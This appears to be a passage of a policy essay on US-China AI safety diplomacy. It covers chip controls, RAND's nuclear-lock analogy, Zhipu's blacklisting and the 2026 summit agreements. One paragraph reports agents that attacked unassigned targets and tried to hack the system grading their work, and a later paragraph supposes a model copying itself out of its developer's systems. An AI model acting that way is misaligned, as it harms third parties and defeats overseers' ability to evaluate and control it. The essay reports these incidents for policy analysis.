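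Bauschard raises a more serious danger than resentment. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. He thinks the United States should keep up with China, but he doubts that anyone has shown how a lead in AI models would turn into military domination. How much military power a lead would bring matters for the talks, because a small lead in models is much less threatening to China than what Amodei says a lead could do.

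Past talks partly support the critics. At the two governments' first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, China protested against American restrictions, and no second round followed under President Biden. That July, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan, showing that it was willing to drop a safety discussion over an unrelated dispute. Yet in November 2024, two years after the main chip controls began, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Resentment seems to make talks less productive without ruling out narrow agreements.

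Controls can also obstruct contact directly. In May 2019, soon after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals because it feared breaking the law. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department reassured it. An American laboratory that wanted to share unpublished testing methods with a blacklisted Chinese developer would face the same uncertainty today. The department could remove much of that uncertainty by writing an exemption for safety testing, similar to the one that has let companies share some less sensitive technology with listed firms since 2022 when they write technical standards together.

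### Do the talks weaken the controls?

Many supporters of strict controls have the opposite worry, that if Washington might trade the controls away, allies will have less reason to give up their own sales to China, and companies will keep their Chinese customers in the hope that the rules will relax. The worry is reasonable, since in 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of one chip to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

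China and the US held the first session of their AI talks inside their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has led on the incident channel, and his Chinese counterparts are officials who negotiate tariffs. This arrangement makes it easy to exchange chips for a vague safety promise or for soybeans. No such exchange has become public, and the November rule went the other way.

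Washington could protect the controls by assigning the safety talks to technical officials with no authority over trade. Those officials could not offer chips, so they could pursue only measures China already wanted to take.

### The sender's own safety record

In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". But in the same essay, he describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading their work. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Leading American companies have also weakened their pledges to pause.

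A Chinese official could reasonably ask why DeepSeek should accept rules that OpenAI does not follow, and what Washington itself is offering to do, since Trump rejected global AI regulation in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Leading American developers still test and disclose much more than Chinese developers do, and an imperfect sender can still be right about what a laggard should change. But a demand will be more persuasive if the sender accepts it too. For example, Washington could send Beijing its own report on the OpenAI incident before asking for any Chinese ones.

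### Locks for nuclear weapons

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) looks for a form of cooperation that would make Chinese AI safer without making it more capable. Its precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s because it worried that an ally or a rogue officer might use the weapons.

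An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech that was apparently meant partly for Soviet listeners. RAND writes that the United States shared the technology, but most of the public evidence is about the general idea, and it is unclear whether Soviet engineers ever received designs or hardware.

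The Soviet Union did develop its own locks. When it broke up in 1991, Moscow kept the codes for the missiles in Ukraine, and Ukraine could not have launched them without a long effort to bypass the controls. That was a very good outcome, but it is hard to say how much the Americans contributed. Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers and already kept tight control over nuclear weapons, so they might have built the locks without any hint from Washington.

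According to RAND, a history of contact between American and Soviet experts helped them cooperate, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also objected to helping Pakistan because they feared that better locks would make its government confident enough to keep its weapons closer to launch, which would raise the overall risk.

### Which safety methods also improve capability?

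Many AI safety methods can also improve the product, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. RAND gives several examples of such methods, and the last column of the table is a rough estimate of what a Chinese developer would gain from them today.

| Safety method | How it can also improve capability | Likely gain from sharing it now |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on human ratings of its answers | Makes it more useful, and can instil any values, including party ideology | Very small, since Chinese developers already do this |
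| Tests of dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks | A developer can train a model on the tests to strengthen those abilities | Possibly large if the tests are unpublished |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Has occasionally inspired more efficient designs | Hard to predict |
| Incident reporting and risk management | Little directly, though it may encourage wider use | Small |

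RAND thinks the safest course is to avoid technical cooperation and focus on the subjects in the bottom row. It also suggests that the two sides discuss "red lines", meaning levels of dangerous ability that should cause alarm, and how to run a government testing institute. The United States might learn from China too, because when RAND wrote its proposal, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design it.

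The advice is probably too cautious about methods that are already public. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published an influential method for training on human ratings in 2017, so refusing to discuss it would not keep it from China. Amodei also expects companies to publish their safety methods so that competitors can adopt them, and Chinese competitors can read them too. Unpublished tests deserve more care, but someone sharing results can tell DeepSeek which safeguards failed without revealing the test questions.

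RAND's Pakistan example applies to AI as well, because people may use a safer model in more dangerous jobs. Suppose an army uses an AI system in 10 sensitive roles, each with a 4% chance of a serious failure in a year. It should expect 0.4 failures a year. A method borrowed from a rival halves the chance to 2%, which persuades the army to use the system in 30 roles. It should now expect 0.6 failures a year. These numbers are invented, and expected failures would fall if the army added fewer than 10 roles. The effect is weaker for chatbots and coding tools, because companies have released them very widely without waiting for them to become safe.

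RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods themselves eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up sharply. Faster progress can also be a reason to share, because a careless developer would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Zhipu was blacklisted and still answered the survey

Zhipu's case comes closest to testing whether a Chinese developer will cooperate on safety while the United States denies it technology.

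| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments |
| December 2024 | The Future of Life Institute scores it 1.11 out of 4 |
| January 2025 | The United States puts it on the Entity List |
| February 2025 | It misses the deadline for publishing a safety framework |
| July 2025 | Its score is 0.62 |
| December 2025 | Its score is 1.12 |
| July 2026 | Its score is 0.88. It has answered the institute's survey but still has no published framework |

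Zhipu's scores provide no good evidence that the blacklisting made its practices worse or better. Its score fell by almost half in the months after the listing, while the other five companies scored in both editions improved. But in the next edition its score was back to its old level, even though the company was still on the list. The institute also changed its indicators and its panel between editions.

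Zhipu's failure to publish a framework is also weak evidence about the effect of the blacklisting, since MiniMax and Mistral missed the same deadline and the US had blacklisted neither. Zhipu may have held back because it was angry about the listing, or it may never have intended to publish.

The survey answer is better evidence, but only for the weak claim that a blacklist does not necessarily end all contact. Zhipu was still willing to describe its safety practices to an American nonprofit after the United States had cut it off from American technology. However, answering questions takes little effort and may bring a better grade. Letting foreign evaluators examine a model before release would demand far more of the company and would need at least tacit approval from Beijing. Liu Shaoshan, one of the researchers quoted by Global Times, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure"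 once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security. A government that sees Zhipu that way is unlikely to open it to foreigners.

Being added to the Entity List did not leave Zhipu desperate for American approval. The company said that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million in an initial public offering in Hong Kong and released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. An offer to remove Zhipu from the list in exchange for a safety framework might still have worked in early 2025, but nobody made one.

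### China's own route

Chinese developers have been more willing to make safety promises at home than abroad. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to China's industry ministry. They included Zhipu, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks by deliberately attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and cannot do.

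Much of this overlaps with the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments did not ask each company to publish the level of risk at which it would stop. There also appears to be no public record of which companies have kept them. One advantage for anyone trying to influence DeepSeek is that a Chinese official can ask the company to honour a promise it made at home without seeming to give in to Washington.

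Chinese regulation has focused on what AI services show to the public. That may be why Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud scored above Meta on current harms in the 2026 index while failing on risk assessment. However, DeepSeek is subject to the same law and only matched Meta on current harms.

Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, which covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to build weapons of mass destruction. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, had published a framework with thresholds for severe risks. These documents show that the ideas behind Western safety frameworks are familiar in China. Chinese AI companies publish technical papers and open weights, but disclose little about severe risks or how they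 decide that a model is safe to release.

A regulator in Beijing could close much of the gap by making the guidance legally binding. Foreign governments can encourage this, and RAND notes that staff at several Chinese institutions doing safety work have already supported international cooperation.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to start new AI safety talks. They made more definite arrangements when Xi visited Washington in September, and their leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials have since described the results more favorably than the documents do.

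| Occasion | What the governments recorded as agreed | What a leader or official said |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting again in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Xi said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI |
| Shenzhen, November | Nothing on AI in China's account of the meeting | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, and Trump said the two sides needed some guardrails |
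| Television interview, 20 November | Nothing | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The September agreement is the firmest of these because both governments put it in writing. China's version is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Xi's remark about misuse comes from China's account of the talks, which Stan described in *'Always under human control'* (2026).

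In November, Beijing recorded the line about human control as Xi's own statement, not a joint decision. The only agreement in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is to draw up an action plan for relations in general. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, but neither government has published a list of them.

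Bessent's claim, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), would be the most important result if it held. It goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to just switching a system on.

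The Shenzhen meeting was also a small test of whether chip controls harm talks. Washington had just made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad, but Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI risks. The effect may come later, as analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new controls to strain the improved relationship. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November session of the AI dialogue had taken place.

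The incident channel still lacks most of what it needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Washington and Beijing could write a similar rule for AI, covering, for example, a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers or attacks a network in the other country.

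Such a rule would reach developers with weak safety practices only through their own governments. Beijing can pass on a warning about a DeepSeek model only if DeepSeek notices a problem and reports it, and a company that does little testing may not notice until the model is in use.
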